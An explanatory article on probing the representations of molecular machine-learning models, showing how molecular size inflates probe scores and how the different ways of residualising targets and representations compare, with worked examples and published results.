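# Residualising probe targets: how removing molecular size and other confounds changes what a representation seems to encode

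## What is a probe, and what does it mean to residualise its target?

Probing is a way to find out what information a trained neural network carries about its inputs. A network turns each input into a long list of numbers on the way to its output. A researcher collects these numbers for many inputs and fits a simple statistical model, the probe, to predict some property of the inputs from them. If the probe predicts well on inputs not used in the fitting, researchers usually conclude that the network "encodes" the property.

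A probe's target is often correlated with other properties. Larger molecules weigh more and tend to have more rings and more polar surface, so a probe that relies on size alone will predict all of these fairly well. To check for this, the researcher residualises the target by subtracting whatever size can predict, then fits the probe to the remainder. Models trained on molecules show the problem unusually clearly because software can compute dozens of properties directly from a molecule's structure, and many of them increase with size.

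### Representations, probes and R²

A model's representation of an input, written z, is the vector of numbers the model assigns to that input. What the coordinates of z stand for is determined by training rather than by design. For instance, in *Molecules Meet Language*, Elabid, Brzoza and colleagues (2026) trained a network to compress a text description of a molecule into 256 numbers and then rebuild the text from those numbers alone. It rebuilt about 98% of the strings without an error. The training used no chemical labels, so any information about a molecule's weight or polarity that can be read from the 256 numbers is a by-product of learning to copy strings.

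Before probing, researchers freeze the model: they leave its weights untouched, so that fitting the probe cannot alter the thing under study. A linear probe then predicts a property y as a weighted sum of the coordinates plus a constant:

ŷ = wᵀz + b

Plain least squares picks the weights w and the constant b that make the squared errors on the training data as small as possible. Ridge regression, which many probing studies use, adds a penalty on large weights and minimises

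Σᵢ (yᵢ − wᵀzᵢ − b)² + λ‖w‖²

where λ sets how heavily the penalty counts. The penalty steadies the fit when z has many coordinates and the data are few. Balaji, Chitsaz and colleagues (2025), in *A Large Scale Investigation of Scaling Limits in Chemical Language Models*, fitted ridge probes for 36 properties this way. They trained on 80% of the molecules, scored on the other 20%, and chose the penalty by cross-validation inside the training part.

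Elabid and colleagues report that ridge beats plain least squares by 0.034 on average. Most of that gap probably comes from some difference between the two fits other than the penalty. A penalty helps by reducing overfitting, and with this much data (about 635,000 training molecules for 256 coordinates) there is almost none to reduce.

The score itself is R², measured on the held-out data:

R² = 1 − (squared error of the probe) / (squared error of always guessing the mean)

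An R² of 1 means every prediction is exact, and an R² of 0 means the probe does no better than ignoring z and guessing the average every time. At 0.75, the probe's squared error is a quarter of what guessing the average would give. Held-out scores can also be negative, when the probe does worse than guessing the average. Elabid and colleagues shuffled the property values among their training molecules before fitting, and the test scores fell to about zero, with some slightly negative. This control rules out chance as the explanation for the original scores, but it doesn't rule out size, because shuffling breaks the property's link to size along with every other link.

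The word "probe" in this sense comes from *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016), which compares its linear classifiers to thermometers placed at many points in a network. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a critical review of the method, traces the practice back slightly further, to work from 2015 that predicted grammatical and semantic properties from word vectors. Belinkov also stresses that a successful probe shows a correlation between the representation and the property, but does not show whether the model uses that information. This limit applies to every score discussed below.

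### Seven descriptors

A descriptor is a number that software calculates directly from a molecule's structure. Seven of them come up again and again:

- Heavy-atom count: the number of atoms other than hydrogen. This is the plainest measure of size.
- Molecular weight: the sum of the atomic weights, hydrogens included.
- Ring count: the number of closed rings of atoms.
- logP: the logarithm of the ratio in which a compound divides between octanol (an oily alcohol) and water. Higher values mean greasier molecules. Software estimates it from the structure.
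- TPSA, topological polar surface area: an estimate of how much of the surface belongs to polar atoms, chiefly oxygen and nitrogen with their hydrogens.
- FractionCSP3: the share of a molecule's carbon atoms that have four single bonds. Flat aromatic molecules score near 0, saturated ones near 1.
- BertzCT: an index of structural complexity. RDKit, the open-source chemistry library behind most of these numbers, computes it as a sum of two terms, one for the complexity of the bonding and one for the distribution of elements other than carbon.

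The worked example in *Descriptor calculation tutorial* (2022) is a molecule with 29 heavy atoms, 3 rings and an estimated logP of 2.65. Its FractionCSP3 is 0.176 because 3 of its 17 carbons are sp3-hybridised.

### How a molecule becomes a string

Many chemical models are built as language models, so they take molecules as text. The standard notation is SMILES, introduced in 1988. It writes atoms as letters, puts branches in parentheses, marks the two atoms that close a ring with matching digits, and usually omits hydrogens. Ethanol is `CCO`, benzene is `c1ccccc1` (lower case marks aromatic atoms) and aspirin is `CC(=O)Oc1ccccc1C(=O)O`.

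A model that writes SMILES can produce invalid strings. Krenn, Ai and colleagues (2022) point out in *SELFIES and the future of molecular string representations* that most combinations of SMILES symbols do not describe any molecule. For example, the string `CC(CCCC` never closes its parenthesis, and `CO=CC` gives an oxygen atom three bonds. Their alternative, SELFIES, has a grammar under which every sequence of symbols decodes to a chemically valid structure.

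*Recent advances in the Self-Referencing Embedded Strings (SELFIES) library* (Lo, Pollice and colleagues, 2023) gives the SELFIES string for benzene as `[C][=C][C][=C][C][=C][Ring1][=Branch1]`. The first six symbols represent the six carbons. `[Ring1]` closes a ring, and the symbol after it is read as a number. Here `[=Branch1]` stands for 4, and the rule adds one, so the ring closes on the fifth atom back. Benzene has no branches, so counting branch symbols can overstate how branched a molecule is.

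Both notations use roughly one symbol per heavy atom, plus extra symbols for rings, branches and (in SMILES) double bonds. The aspirin string has 21 characters, 13 for atoms and 8 for the rest. Longer strings therefore usually mean bigger molecules, but molecules of the same size can have strings of different lengths. Hexane and benzene both have six heavy atoms, but hexane takes six SELFIES symbols and benzene takes eight.

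In real collections the relation is very tight. Elabid and colleagues measured rank correlations with SELFIES length of 0.976 for heavy-atom count, 0.946 for molecular weight and 0.904 for BertzCT, where 1 would mean that sorting by length and sorting by the descriptor give the same order. The four molecule collections that Balaji and colleagues used line up the same way:

| Collection | Median heavy atoms | Median SMILES tokens |
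|---|---|---|
| MOSES | 21 | 28 |
| PubChem | 24 | 47 |
| ChEMBL | 27 | 48 |
| ZINC-22 | 29 | 52 |

A token is the unit into which a model's software splits the string, and developers can choose different ways to split it. Balaji and colleagues count about 155 tokens for a typical PubChem molecule in SELFIES and 47 in SMILES. If each bracketed symbol were one token, the notation alone could not explain such a large gap. Token counts are therefore comparable only within one tokenisation scheme. Within a scheme, token count is a good proxy for molecular size, and it is available to a model that processes a molecule token by token before the model has captured any chemistry.

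### Confounds, and the four quantities

In this kind of study, a variable c counts as a confound for a property y if c predicts y across the molecules in the dataset and c can itself be predicted from the representation z. A probe for y can then reach a high score by relying on c. This differs from the definition in causal inference, which is about what causes what, because a variable can meet both conditions without causing anything.

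The researcher chooses which variables go into c. Heavy-atom count is an obvious candidate. Elabid and colleagues instead used four statistics of the SELFIES string: length in tokens, number of branch tokens, number of ring tokens, and token entropy, which is higher when the tokens are spread more evenly over many different symbols.

Given y, z and c, four quantities follow. The raw score is the held-out R² of a probe that predicts y from z. The confound-only score is the R² from predicting y with c, with no neural network involved. The residual target is whatever that second prediction misses:

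r = y − ŷ(c)

The residual score is the R² of a new probe that predicts r from the unadjusted representation z. Other versions also adjust z, or compare two regressions, and they measure different things. Elabid and colleagues regress the target on the confounds using only the training molecules, then apply that fit to the rest, so that the test molecules do not influence it.

### Six molecules

A small case shows what residualisation leaves behind. Take molecular weight as the property and heavy-atom count as the confound, for six familiar compounds. The least-squares line through them is approximately

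weight = 14.3 × heavy atoms + 0.9

| Molecule | Formula | Heavy atoms | Weight | Weight on the line | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benzene | C₆H₆ | 6 | 78.1 | 86.7 | −8.6 |
| Aspirin | C₉H₈O₄ | 13 | 180.2 | 186.8 | −6.6 |
| Caffeine | C₈H₁₀N₄O₂ | 14 | 194.2 | 201.1 | −6.9 |
| Ibuprofen | C₁₃H₁₈O₂ | 15 | 206.3 | 215.4 | −9.1 |
| Triclosan | C₁₂H₇Cl₃O₂ | 17 | 289.5 | 243.9 | +45.6 |
| Cholesterol | C₂₇H₄₆O | 28 | 386.7 | 401.2 | −14.5 |

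The line accounts for 95.4% of the variance in weight. A positive residual means that a molecule weighs more than its number of atoms would suggest. Cholesterol has the highest weight in the table but the lowest residual, while triclosan, an antibacterial once common in soap, has by far the highest residual. This is because three of triclosan's atoms are chlorine, and a chlorine atom weighs about three times as much as a carbon atom. The residual target is still called "molecular weight", but it now mostly measures which elements a molecule contains.

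A molecule's residual also depends on which other molecules are used to fit the line. Triclosan pulls the line upwards, which is why the other five molecules fall below it. Refitting the line without triclosan raises the residuals of aspirin and caffeine to +1.8 and +1.9.

Some effect of size also remains in the residuals. Benzene has the lowest weight per heavy atom in the table, 13.0 against cholesterol's 13.8, but cholesterol has the more negative residual because its small shortfall per atom adds up over 28 atoms. Subtracting a straight-line fit removes the average trend with size, but the spread around that trend can still grow with size.

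### Two different claims

Now suppose that a model represented each molecule by a single number, its heavy-atom count. A linear probe for molecular weight, fitted to these six molecules and scored on them, would reach R² = 0.954. The confound-only score would also be 0.954, because the probe and the confound regression are the same line, and the residual score would be 0. From the probe's score alone, most people would be tempted to say that the model has learned molecular weight.

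A raw score can support the claim that the probe predicts y, but not the claim that the representation contains information about y beyond size. For the one-number model, only the first claim is true. A real representation has hundreds of coordinates and surely contains more than an atom count, but we cannot tell from the raw score alone how much of the additional information is about y.

The word "holds" can mean either that z contains the information or that a linear probe can read it. A SELFIES string fixes a molecule's structure, which fixes every descriptor in the list above. A network that can rebuild 98% of its strings from z must have kept nearly everything needed to calculate those descriptors. So if "holds" only means "contains", the second claim is close to guaranteed for the model of Elabid and colleagues, even without a probe. Alain and Bengio illustrate the difference with a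 photograph of a lion and a printout of an image file's raw bytes. The bytes contain more information, but only the photograph is useful to someone who needs to run. A high residual score on a linear probe means that a weighted sum can recover information about y beyond size, but a score of zero doesn't rule out that z contains this information in a form that a weighted sum can't recover.

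## Why does molecular size so often dominate a probe's score?

The one-number model in the last section scored 0.954 on molecular weight using only size. Real models resemble it more than one might expect, because many descriptors are sums over atoms, and the usual ways of turning a molecule into a single vector make its size easy to recover with a weighted sum of the vector's entries.

### Properties that add up over atoms

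Molecular weight is by definition a sum over atoms. Software estimates logP and TPSA in much the same way, by looking up a contribution for each atom or small group and adding them up.

To see how much of such a property size can explain, suppose that a molecule has n heavy atoms, with any hydrogens counted as part of the atom they are attached to. Each heavy atom contributes an amount with mean a and variance s², independently of the others and of n. Molecules with n atoms then have an average value of a·n and a variance of n·s². Across a whole collection, where n varies too, the variance is

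Var(y) = a² Var(n) + E[n] s²

The term a² Var(n) arises because molecules have different numbers of atoms. The term E[n] s² arises because molecules with the same number of atoms have different atoms. The best prediction of y from n alone is a·n, so the confound-only score for heavy-atom count is

a² Var(n) / Var(y)

The example below uses illustrative values of a and s for a collection whose molecules average 25 heavy atoms, with a standard deviation of 6.

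| Property | a | s | a² Var(n) | E[n] s² | Share explained by size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like weight | 14 | 4 | 7,056 | 400 | 0.95 |
| Like TPSA | 3.75 | 6.5 | 506 | 1,056 | 0.32 |
| Like logP | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.36 | 6.25 | 0.05 |

The heavy atoms in a typical organic molecule have similar weights. A carbon with its hydrogens weighs 12 to 15, a nitrogen about 14 and an oxygen 16, so the number of atoms largely determines the molecule's weight. For logP, most carbons raise the value while most oxygens and nitrogens lower it. These contributions largely cancel, so logP depends far more on which atoms a molecule has than on how many. The TPSA row assumes that a quarter of the atoms are polar and contribute 15 square ångströms each, while the rest contribute nothing. In aspirin, for instance, the entire TPSA of 63.6 square ångströms comes from four oxygens.

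The share of the variance that molecular size explains depends on how large a is relative to s. In this collection, size explains half the variance when a is 0.83 times s, and more than half when the ratio is higher.

These shares also depend on how much size varies in the collection. If the standard deviation of n is 2 instead of 6, as it might be after filtering by size, the share for weight drops from 0.95 to 0.66. If it is 12, the share for weight rises to 0.99 and the share for logP rises from 0.05 to 0.19. The same model can therefore get a much higher raw score for the same property on a collection with a wider range of sizes, without having learned any more chemistry.

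The independence assumption is false for real molecules. Some carry several chlorines and others carry none, so the average contribution per atom varies between molecules. If that average has a standard deviation of 1 for the weight-like property, the share explained by size falls to 0.87. But if the larger molecules in a collection happen to be greasier, size will explain a much larger share of logP than 0.05. The formula explains why weight and logP behave so differently, but the confound-only score has to come from the data.

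### Extensive and intensive properties

Physicists call a quantity extensive if it grows with the amount of matter, as mass and volume do, and intensive if it doesn't depend on the amount, as with temperature and density. The ratio of two extensive quantities is intensive. In a loose sense, a single molecule's weight and heavy-atom count are extensive, while its FractionCSP3, a ratio of two carbon counts, is intensive.

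This is a useful but fallible first guess about which probe scores to distrust. The logP-like property is a sum over atoms, yet size explains only 5% of it. Ring count is also a sum over atoms, though less obviously. In a connected molecule, it equals the number of bonds between heavy atoms, minus the number of heavy atoms, plus one. An atom with three heavy neighbours therefore adds a half, an atom with two adds nothing, and an atom at the end of a chain subtracts a half. These contributions partly cancel, as they do for logP.

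Size can also predict intensive properties when it correlates with composition. Under the assumptions above, the average contribution y/n has the same expected value at every size, so atom count would score 0 on it. In a real collection, however, larger molecules may also be more aromatic, and size would then predict an intensive property that depends on aromaticity.

Switching from bits per token to bits per molecule can reverse a ranking. Balaji and colleagues measured how well their 32-million-parameter models predict molecular strings, where fewer bits mean better prediction. SELFIES needed fewer bits per token than SMILES (0.33 against 1.02) but more bits per molecule (50.9 against 48.1), because a SELFIES string has many more tokens in their scheme.

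### How pooling keeps or removes size

A network usually computes one vector for each atom or token, while a probe needs one vector for the whole molecule. Combining them is called pooling. The simplest method adds the vectors:

z = h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ

Let μ be the average of these vectors over the collection. Then z equals n·μ plus the sum of the atoms' deviations from μ. Unless μ is zero, there are weights w for which wᵀμ = 1, and with those weights the probe's output is n plus some noise. With hundreds of coordinates to combine, a probe can usually find such weights that also keep the noise small. Each coordinate of a sum-pooled vector is itself an additive property with its own a and s, so the variance formula applies to the representation as well as to the target.

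Mean pooling divides the sum by n. The term n·μ becomes μ, which is the same for every molecule, and the direct count disappears. Size can still get through in other ways:

- **Position.** Language models need some information about the order of tokens. If one coordinate of each token's vector increases steadily with its position, the average over a string of T tokens is proportional to (T + 1)/2, plus a constant. A linear probe can then recover the length exactly.
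- **Special tokens.** Many models add a marker at the start of each string. A coordinate that is 1 for this marker and 0 elsewhere averages to 1/T. For lengths spread evenly from 13 to 37, a straight line in 1/T predicts T with an R² of 0.92.
- **Information shared between atoms.** In a graph network, atoms repeatedly exchange information with their neighbours. After enough rounds, each atom's vector may reflect the size of the whole molecule, and averaging does not remove something that every atom carries.

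Mean pooling also makes the vectors of large molecules cluster more tightly around μ, because more deviations average out. A linear probe can't use this difference in spread directly, because it doesn't shift the vectors in any one direction, but a more flexible probe could.

Some models have no pooling step that could discard size. The SELFIES autoencoder of Elabid and colleagues has to rebuild a string, including where it ends, from 256 numbers, so those numbers must determine its length.

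Petersen, Tirsgaard and colleagues (2026) used both kinds of pooling in *Atom-JEPA*. Their network learns from three-dimensional structures by predicting its own representation of one part of a molecule or crystal from the rest. They summed the atom vectors when training it further to predict quantum-chemical properties, several of which are energies that grow with the number of atoms, but averaged them when analysing what the representation contains. "The representation" can therefore mean two different vectors within one study, and size is much easier to read from the summed one.

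The ridge penalty also favours size. It shrinks the probe's weights most along directions in which the representation varies little. If size shifts many coordinates at once, the representation varies a lot along that direction, and the penalty barely shrinks the weight along it. A fainter signal, such as one for chlorine content, may lose most of its weight. The effect is strongest when there are few molecules relative to the number of coordinates, because cross-validation then tends to choose a larger penalty.

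### What published scores can support

In *Rethinking Molecular Text Representations for LLMs*, Raja, Morris and Chai (2026) wrote the same 1,000 molecules in nine notations and passed them through Qwen3-4B, an open-weight general-purpose language model. They fitted ridge probes for molecular weight, logP and TPSA to the activations at layer 24 of 36. MolJSON, which lists atoms and bonds explicitly and appeared after the model's release, gave the best scores. SMILES variants also did well, while CML, an older format that also lists atoms and bonds, did worse.

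Size does not straightforwardly undermine their claim that the model encodes the notations differently. The molecules are the same in every notation, so heavy-atom count predicts their weight equally well in each. But the gaps in score between notations could reflect how easily a probe can read size from each one, rather than how much other chemistry it can read. MolJSON gives atoms numbered labels such as C1 and C2, which puts something close to an atom count in the text. That can't be the whole explanation, since CML also lists every atom. Fitting a separate probe for heavy-atom count on each notation would help show whether size explains the gaps.

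Balaji and colleagues report that as their models grow from 0.5 million to 1 billion parameters, the average R² rises from 0.74 to 0.94 for physicochemical descriptors and from 0.68 to 0.82 for docking scores, which estimate how well a molecule binds to a protein. To compare how quickly different properties become readable during training, they measure each probe's improvement over a randomly initialised network.

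A score based on size alone would be the same for all these models, so it cannot explain the rise. Larger models do make more information available to a linear probe, though some of that information may be size itself. The level of 0.94 is harder to interpret than the increase, because the group of descriptors includes molecular weight, and an atom count alone might predict that about as well.

Petersen and colleagues report the comparison needed to interpret these levels. For each probe of the representation, they also fitted one probe to composition and size, and another to the representation, composition and size together. For crystals, the baseline consists of 118 elemental fractions and four functions of the number of atoms N in the repeating cell: N, ln N, N² and N³. The powers and the logarithm let a linear model follow a curved relation with size. They sampled 50,000 molecules and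 50,000 crystals, and split them so that no molecular scaffold (the core of rings and linkers) or crystal composition appears in both training and test data.

| Target | Composition and size | Representation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring count (molecules) | 0.706 | 0.909 | 0.958 |
| Aromatic fraction (molecules) | 0.642 | 0.848 | 0.856 |
| Radius of gyration (molecules) | 0.615 | 0.964 | 0.969 |
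| Log volume per atom (crystals) | 0.942 | 0.854 | 0.973 |
| Neighbours within 3 Å (crystals) | 0.794 | 0.814 | 0.894 |

The radius of gyration measures how far a molecule's atoms lie from its centre, so it depends on shape as well as size. Adding the representation to the baseline improves R² most for this target, from 0.615 to 0.969. For ring count, R² rises from 0.706 to 0.958. These large gains support the claim that the representation contains structural information beyond composition and size. But the raw score of 0.909 for ring count would have looked much more impressive to a reader who did not know that the baseline reaches 0.706.

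For crystal volume, a regression on composition and atom count reaches an R² of 0.942 without the network, while a probe on the network's representation reaches 0.854. The probe's score alone is therefore not good evidence that the network learned how tightly atoms pack. Adding the representation to the regression raises the score to 0.973, so the representation does contain something about volume that the baseline lacks, which comparing 0.854 with 0.942 would not show.

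Formation energy, the energy change when a crystal forms from its elements, shows the same pattern. The representation alone scores 0.712, below the 0.861 from composition, size and nine simple geometric measurements, but combining it with these descriptors gives 0.908. Petersen and colleagues describe the representation as complementary to explicit descriptors, which is about the strongest claim these results support.

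The baseline doesn't isolate the effect of size, because it combines size with composition and the table gives no score for size alone. Aromatic fraction and volume per atom are both intensive, so the baseline probably predicts them mostly from composition. For example, aromatic rings contain fewer hydrogens per carbon than saturated ones, and atoms of different elements take up different amounts of space.

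The choice of metric can also hide the gap. On 32,252 molecules sorted into chemical families, the baseline's average AUROC was 0.874 and the representation's was 0.964. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen member of a family ranks above a randomly chosen non-member. On average precision, which penalises false positives near the top of the ranking more heavily, the baseline scored 0.186 and the representation 0.547.

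Plotting a representation does not replace comparing it with a baseline. When Petersen and colleagues projected the molecular representation into two dimensions and coloured it by weight and ring count, they saw little separation, although a linear probe recovered ring count with an R² of 0.909. Their untrained network, by contrast, visibly grouped molecules by formula.

### Correcting for size in drug discovery

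Medicinal chemists ran into the same problem when comparing how strongly molecules bind to proteins. Docking software places a molecule in a protein's binding site and estimates how strongly it binds, largely by adding up the contacts between the two. More atoms usually make more contacts, at least until the site is full, so a large molecule can outscore a smaller one that fits better.

In *Molecule CLA*, Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2024) used the docking program Glide to calculate nine quantities for 140,697 molecules against ten proteins. They link Glide's van der Waals term to size and polarisability, and its hydrophobic and hydrogen-bond terms to the type and number of atoms. Linear probes fitted to 904 ordinary descriptors did better on every quantity than those fitted to the representations of any of the nine pretrained networks. When the probe was a small neural network, some of the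 representations did better than the descriptors. The descriptors include atom counts and much else, so the comparison shows that a simple baseline can be strong, but not how much of its strength comes from size.

The standard correction for measured binding is ligand efficiency, the binding free energy per heavy atom (a ligand is a molecule that binds to a protein):

LE = −ΔG / N

−ΔG is roughly 1.4 kilocalories per mole for each factor of ten by which the binding concentration lies below 1 mole per litre (1 M). Ligand efficiency is popular in fragment-based discovery, where chemists start from small, weakly binding molecules and enlarge them. A fragment with 14 heavy atoms that binds at 0.1 millimolar (10⁻⁴ M) scores 1.4 × 4 / 14 = 0.40. A compound with 35 heavy atoms that binds at 1 nanomolar (10⁻⁹ M) scores 1.4 × 9 / 35 = 0.36. The larger compound binds 100,000 times more strongly, but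 the fragment has slightly more binding energy per heavy atom.

One objection is that N counts all heavy atoms equally, although a chlorine is much bigger than a carbon. Some variants of the measure divide by molecular weight or polar surface area instead. Binding strength also doesn't keep growing in proportion to size, so the ratio tends to fall as molecules get larger. Dividing by N can therefore replace a bias towards large molecules with a bias towards small ones.

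The 1 M reference is also only a convention, and the ranking depends on it. With a 1 millimolar reference, the fragment scores 0.10 and the larger compound 0.24, which reverses their order. The change subtracts the same amount from both values of −ΔG, but dividing by N makes the loss larger for the smaller molecule.

If a property varies with molecular size n along a line y = α·n + β, dividing by n gives α + β/n, which still depends on size unless β is zero. Fitting the line and subtracting it removes that dependence. Adding a constant to every value of y moves the intercept but leaves each molecule's distance from the line unchanged.

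## How is a confound regressed out, and what does each version measure?

A researcher can subtract the size trend from the property, from the representation or from both, or can instead give the probe the atom count as an extra input. Papers describe all four methods as controlling for size, yet on the same molecules and representation their scores can be as far apart as 0.09 and 0.47. Most of that difference arises because the scores are fractions of different quantities. The rest comes from a weakness in the method that adjusts only the property.

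### Four procedures

Each procedure starts with a property y, one or more confounds c and a representation z for every molecule. The molecules are split into training and test sets, and every regression is fitted on the training set.

In the *target-only* version, a probe predicts the residual target r (y minus its prediction from c) from the unadjusted z. Elabid and colleagues do this, but they use the residual scores only to shortlist properties for a further test, in which they shift a molecule's vector along the probe's weights and decode the result.

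The *representation-only* version regresses each coordinate of z on c and subtracts the predictions, leaving the residual representation z̃. It then fits a probe that predicts the original y from z̃. *Information Routing in Atomistic Foundation Models* (Steier, 2026) uses this procedure on networks that predict molecular properties from atomic positions. Its confounds are the fractions of carbon, hydrogen, nitrogen, oxygen and fluorine atoms, plus the total number of atoms.

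Another version regresses the confound out of both the target and the representation, then fits a probe that predicts r from z̃, both computed as above. Lu, Li and Bian (*Reasoning or Just Prompting?*, 2026) do this for LatentChem, a chemical language model that carries out intermediate steps in continuous vectors instead of words. They measure size by heavy-atom count and SMILES token count.

In the *added inputs* version, the researcher leaves y and z unchanged, fits one regression of y on c and another on c and z together, and reports how much the held-out R² rises. The comparisons for molecules and crystals in the last section used this method. *Confounds in neuroimaging* warns against adding confounds to a decoder's inputs, because they contain the information that the researcher wants to keep out of the prediction. This is a good reason not to report the combined score by itself, since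 a useless representation would still get the full confound-only score, but subtracting the confound-only score removes the problem.

### The Frisch-Waugh-Lovell theorem

The Frisch-Waugh-Lovell theorem, a standard result about least squares, relates these procedures. Regressing y on c and z together gives the same coefficients on z as regressing r on z̃.

Econometricians named the theorem after papers from 1933 and 1963, according to *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024). *The Frisch-Waugh-Lovell Theorem for Standard Errors* (Ding, 2020) traces it to Yule in 1907 and stresses that it is pure linear algebra. It therefore holds in any dataset, however the data were generated.

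The proof takes three steps. First, write z as the part that c predicts plus the remainder:

z = ẑ(c) + z̃

First, ẑ(c) is a linear function of c, so a regression that includes c can make the same predictions from z̃ as from z, and only the coefficients on c change. Second, least squares makes z̃ uncorrelated with c, so the regression on c and z̃ splits into two separate regressions, and the one on z̃ gives the coefficients we want. Third, y and r differ only by a linear function of c, which is uncorrelated with z̃, so regressing either of them on z̃ gives the same coefficients.

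The third step shows that adjusting the target is optional. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) says that residualising the predictor is crucial but residualising the outcome is not. The theorem therefore covers adjusting both the representation and the target, as well as adjusting only the representation. Either procedure recovers the weights that the probe would have had with c as an extra input.

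The theorem does not cover the target-only procedure. There the probe still receives ẑ(c), the part of z that follows size. This part is uncorrelated with r, so it acts like noise added to the probe's input. When z is a single number with correlation ρ to a single confound, the effect is easy to calculate. The covariance of r with z is the same as its covariance with z̃, but least squares divides it by the variance of z instead of the variance of z̃, which is smaller by a factor of 1 − ρ². The coefficient therefore comes out as

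target-only coefficient = (1 − ρ²) × coefficient from the joint regression

At a correlation of 0.7 with size, the target-only coefficient is about half what it should be.

Freckleton (2002) described this bias in *On the Misuse of Residuals in Ecology*, which criticised the common practice of regressing an outcome on a nuisance variable and then regressing the residuals on the variable of interest. The estimates are biased when the two predictors are correlated, as they usually are in ecological data. Ordinary multiple regression avoids this bias and, in Freckleton's words, "achieves what residual regression claims to do".

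The theorem also holds for ridge regression, provided the penalty applies to the weights on z but not to those on c. If the penalty applies to all the weights, it also shrinks the coefficient on size, and the weights on z then fit some of the size trend that the shrunken coefficient misses.

### Which R² each procedure gives

Probing studies usually report R² rather than coefficients, so the more useful results are about R². The ones below hold exactly for linear least squares with unlimited data. Let R²(c) be the confound-only score and R²(c, z) the score from confounds and representation together. The added-inputs procedure gives the gain over the confound:

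ΔR² = R²(c, z) − R²(c)

The representation-only procedure gives the same number, ΔR². Because c and z̃ are uncorrelated, the variance they explain together is the sum of what each explains alone. The R² from predicting y with z̃ is therefore R²(c, z) − R²(c), which is ΔR².

Adjusting both y and z leaves the amount of explained variance unchanged but compares it with a smaller total. The variance of r is only 1 − R²(c) times the variance of y, so the score is

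partial R² = ΔR² / (1 − R²(c))

For the target-only procedure, take any set of weights w. The probe's prediction wᵀz is the sum of wᵀz̃ and wᵀẑ(c). The second piece is uncorrelated with both r and z̃, so its variance simply adds to the error:

mean squared error = E[(r − wᵀz̃)²] + Var(wᵀẑ(c))

The first term is the error that the same weights would give on z̃. The second term is never negative, so a target-only score cannot exceed the partial R².

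The two are equal if z is uncorrelated with c. They are also equal if a linear probe can read c exactly from z. In that case z̃ is itself a linear function of z, and the probe can subtract the size trend without help. For a single number z and a single confound, the shortfall is the same factor as before:

target-only score = (1 − ρ²) × partial R²

| Procedure | Probe predicts | Probe's input | Score with unlimited data |
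|---|---|---|---|
| Target only | r | z | At most the partial R² |
| Representation only | y | z̃ | ΔR² |
| Both | r | z̃ | Partial R² |
| Added inputs | y | c and z | ΔR², after subtracting R²(c) |

Representation-only scores therefore cannot be high when size predicts the property well. Heavy-atom count explained 95.4% of the variance in weight among the six molecules in the first section, so no representation of them could have scored more than 0.046. A partial R², by contrast, can reach 1 for any property.

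Ding notes that regressing the original y on z̃ gives the right coefficients but the wrong residuals for computing standard errors, because the residuals still contain the size trend that z̃ can't explain. The representation-only score is lower than the partial R² for the same reason.

### A worked example

Suppose that a property follows

y = 0.9c + 0.3u + noise

where c is size, u is some chemical feature unrelated to size, both have variance 1, and the noise has variance 0.10 and is independent of both. The variance of y is then 0.81 + 0.09 + 0.10 = 1. Size alone scores 0.81. The residual target is 0.3u plus the noise, with a variance of 0.19, of which u accounts for 0.09. The highest possible partial R² is therefore 0.09/0.19, or 0.47.

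The table gives the scores of five representations, four of which consist of a single number.

| Representation z | Raw | Target only | Representation only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c | 0.81 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| u | 0.09 | 0.47 | 0.09 | 0.47 |
| c and u, separately | 0.90 | 0.47 | 0.09 | 0.47 |
| (c + u)/√2 | 0.72 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.47 |
| (c − u)/√2 | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.47 |

The representation that contains only size has a raw score of 0.81, compared with 0.09 for the one that contains only chemistry. Every adjusted score ranks the chemistry representation higher.

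The last two rows show the weakness of the target-only procedure. Together, (c + u)/√2 and c determine u exactly, so this representation contains everything about u once size is known, and its partial R² is the full 0.47. But a probe given only the mixture can't separate the two parts. Half of the mixture's variance is size, and the score falls by half, to 0.24. The coefficient on z also falls by half, from 0.42 in the joint regression to 0.21 in the target-only probe.

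Changing the plus sign to a minus doesn't change what information the representation adds beyond size, and the adjusted scores stay the same. The raw score drops from 0.72 to 0.18 because a larger z now means a larger molecule with less of the feature u, and these have opposite effects on y.

Real representations fall somewhere between a mixture and a clean separation. Suppose one coordinate of z is (c + u)/√2 and the other is a copy of size with added noise of variance 1/9. A linear probe can then predict size from z with an R² of 0.91. The target-only score rises from 0.24 to 0.43, because a probe can cancel out more of size when it can predict size more accurately from z.

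A high target-only score can be trusted, since the partial R² must be at least as high. A low one may mean that z adds nothing, or that z contains the information but mixes it with size. Reporting how well a linear probe predicts c from the same z helps distinguish these cases, because when that score is close to 1, the gap between the target-only score and the partial R² is usually small. Elabid and colleagues find that their four string statistics are strongly encoded in the latent space, so their residual scores are probably not far below the partial R².

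One could also treat the target-only score as a test of whether a probe can read the extra chemistry from z alone. This test seems unnecessary for molecules, because anyone who has the molecule can count its atoms.

### The choice of denominator in published results

Lu and colleagues' results show how much the choice between ΔR² and partial R² can matter. They averaged LatentChem's ten continuous vectors for each of 200 molecules and removed size from both the averaged vectors and the properties. After predicting the held-out residuals, they added the size prediction back, scored the sum against the original property, and subtracted the size-only score to get ΔR². The last column below divides ΔR² by the share of variance that size leaves unexplained.

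| Property | Size only | Size and vectors | ΔR² | Partial R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular weight | 0.984 | 0.983 | 0.000 | −0.02 |
| logP | 0.639 | 0.783 | 0.144 | 0.40 |
| TPSA | 0.819 | 0.908 | 0.089 | 0.49 |
| Ring count | 0.472 | 0.863 | 0.391 | 0.74 |

The combined score for molecular weight is 0.983, but the vectors add nothing the probe can use beyond the two size measures. Ring count gains the most from the vectors on either scale.

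Whether logP or TPSA ranks higher depends on the denominator. Beyond what size explains, the vectors account for a larger share of the total variance in logP than in TPSA, but they account for a larger share of the variance that size leaves unexplained in TPSA than in logP. With only 200 molecules, neither order is secure. The 95% intervals for ΔR² overlap, running from 0.047 to 0.258 for logP and from 0.052 to 0.158 for TPSA. Even with perfect measurements, however, the ranking would still depend on which share is used.

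The crystal volumes in the last section are a more extreme case. Adding the representation to composition and size raised R² from 0.942 to 0.973, and a ΔR² of 0.031 looks negligible. The partial R² is 0.53, so the representation explains about half of the variance that the baseline missed. Both numbers are accurate, but a paper that reports only one gives a one-sided picture. Reporting the confound-only R² alongside either number lets readers calculate the other.

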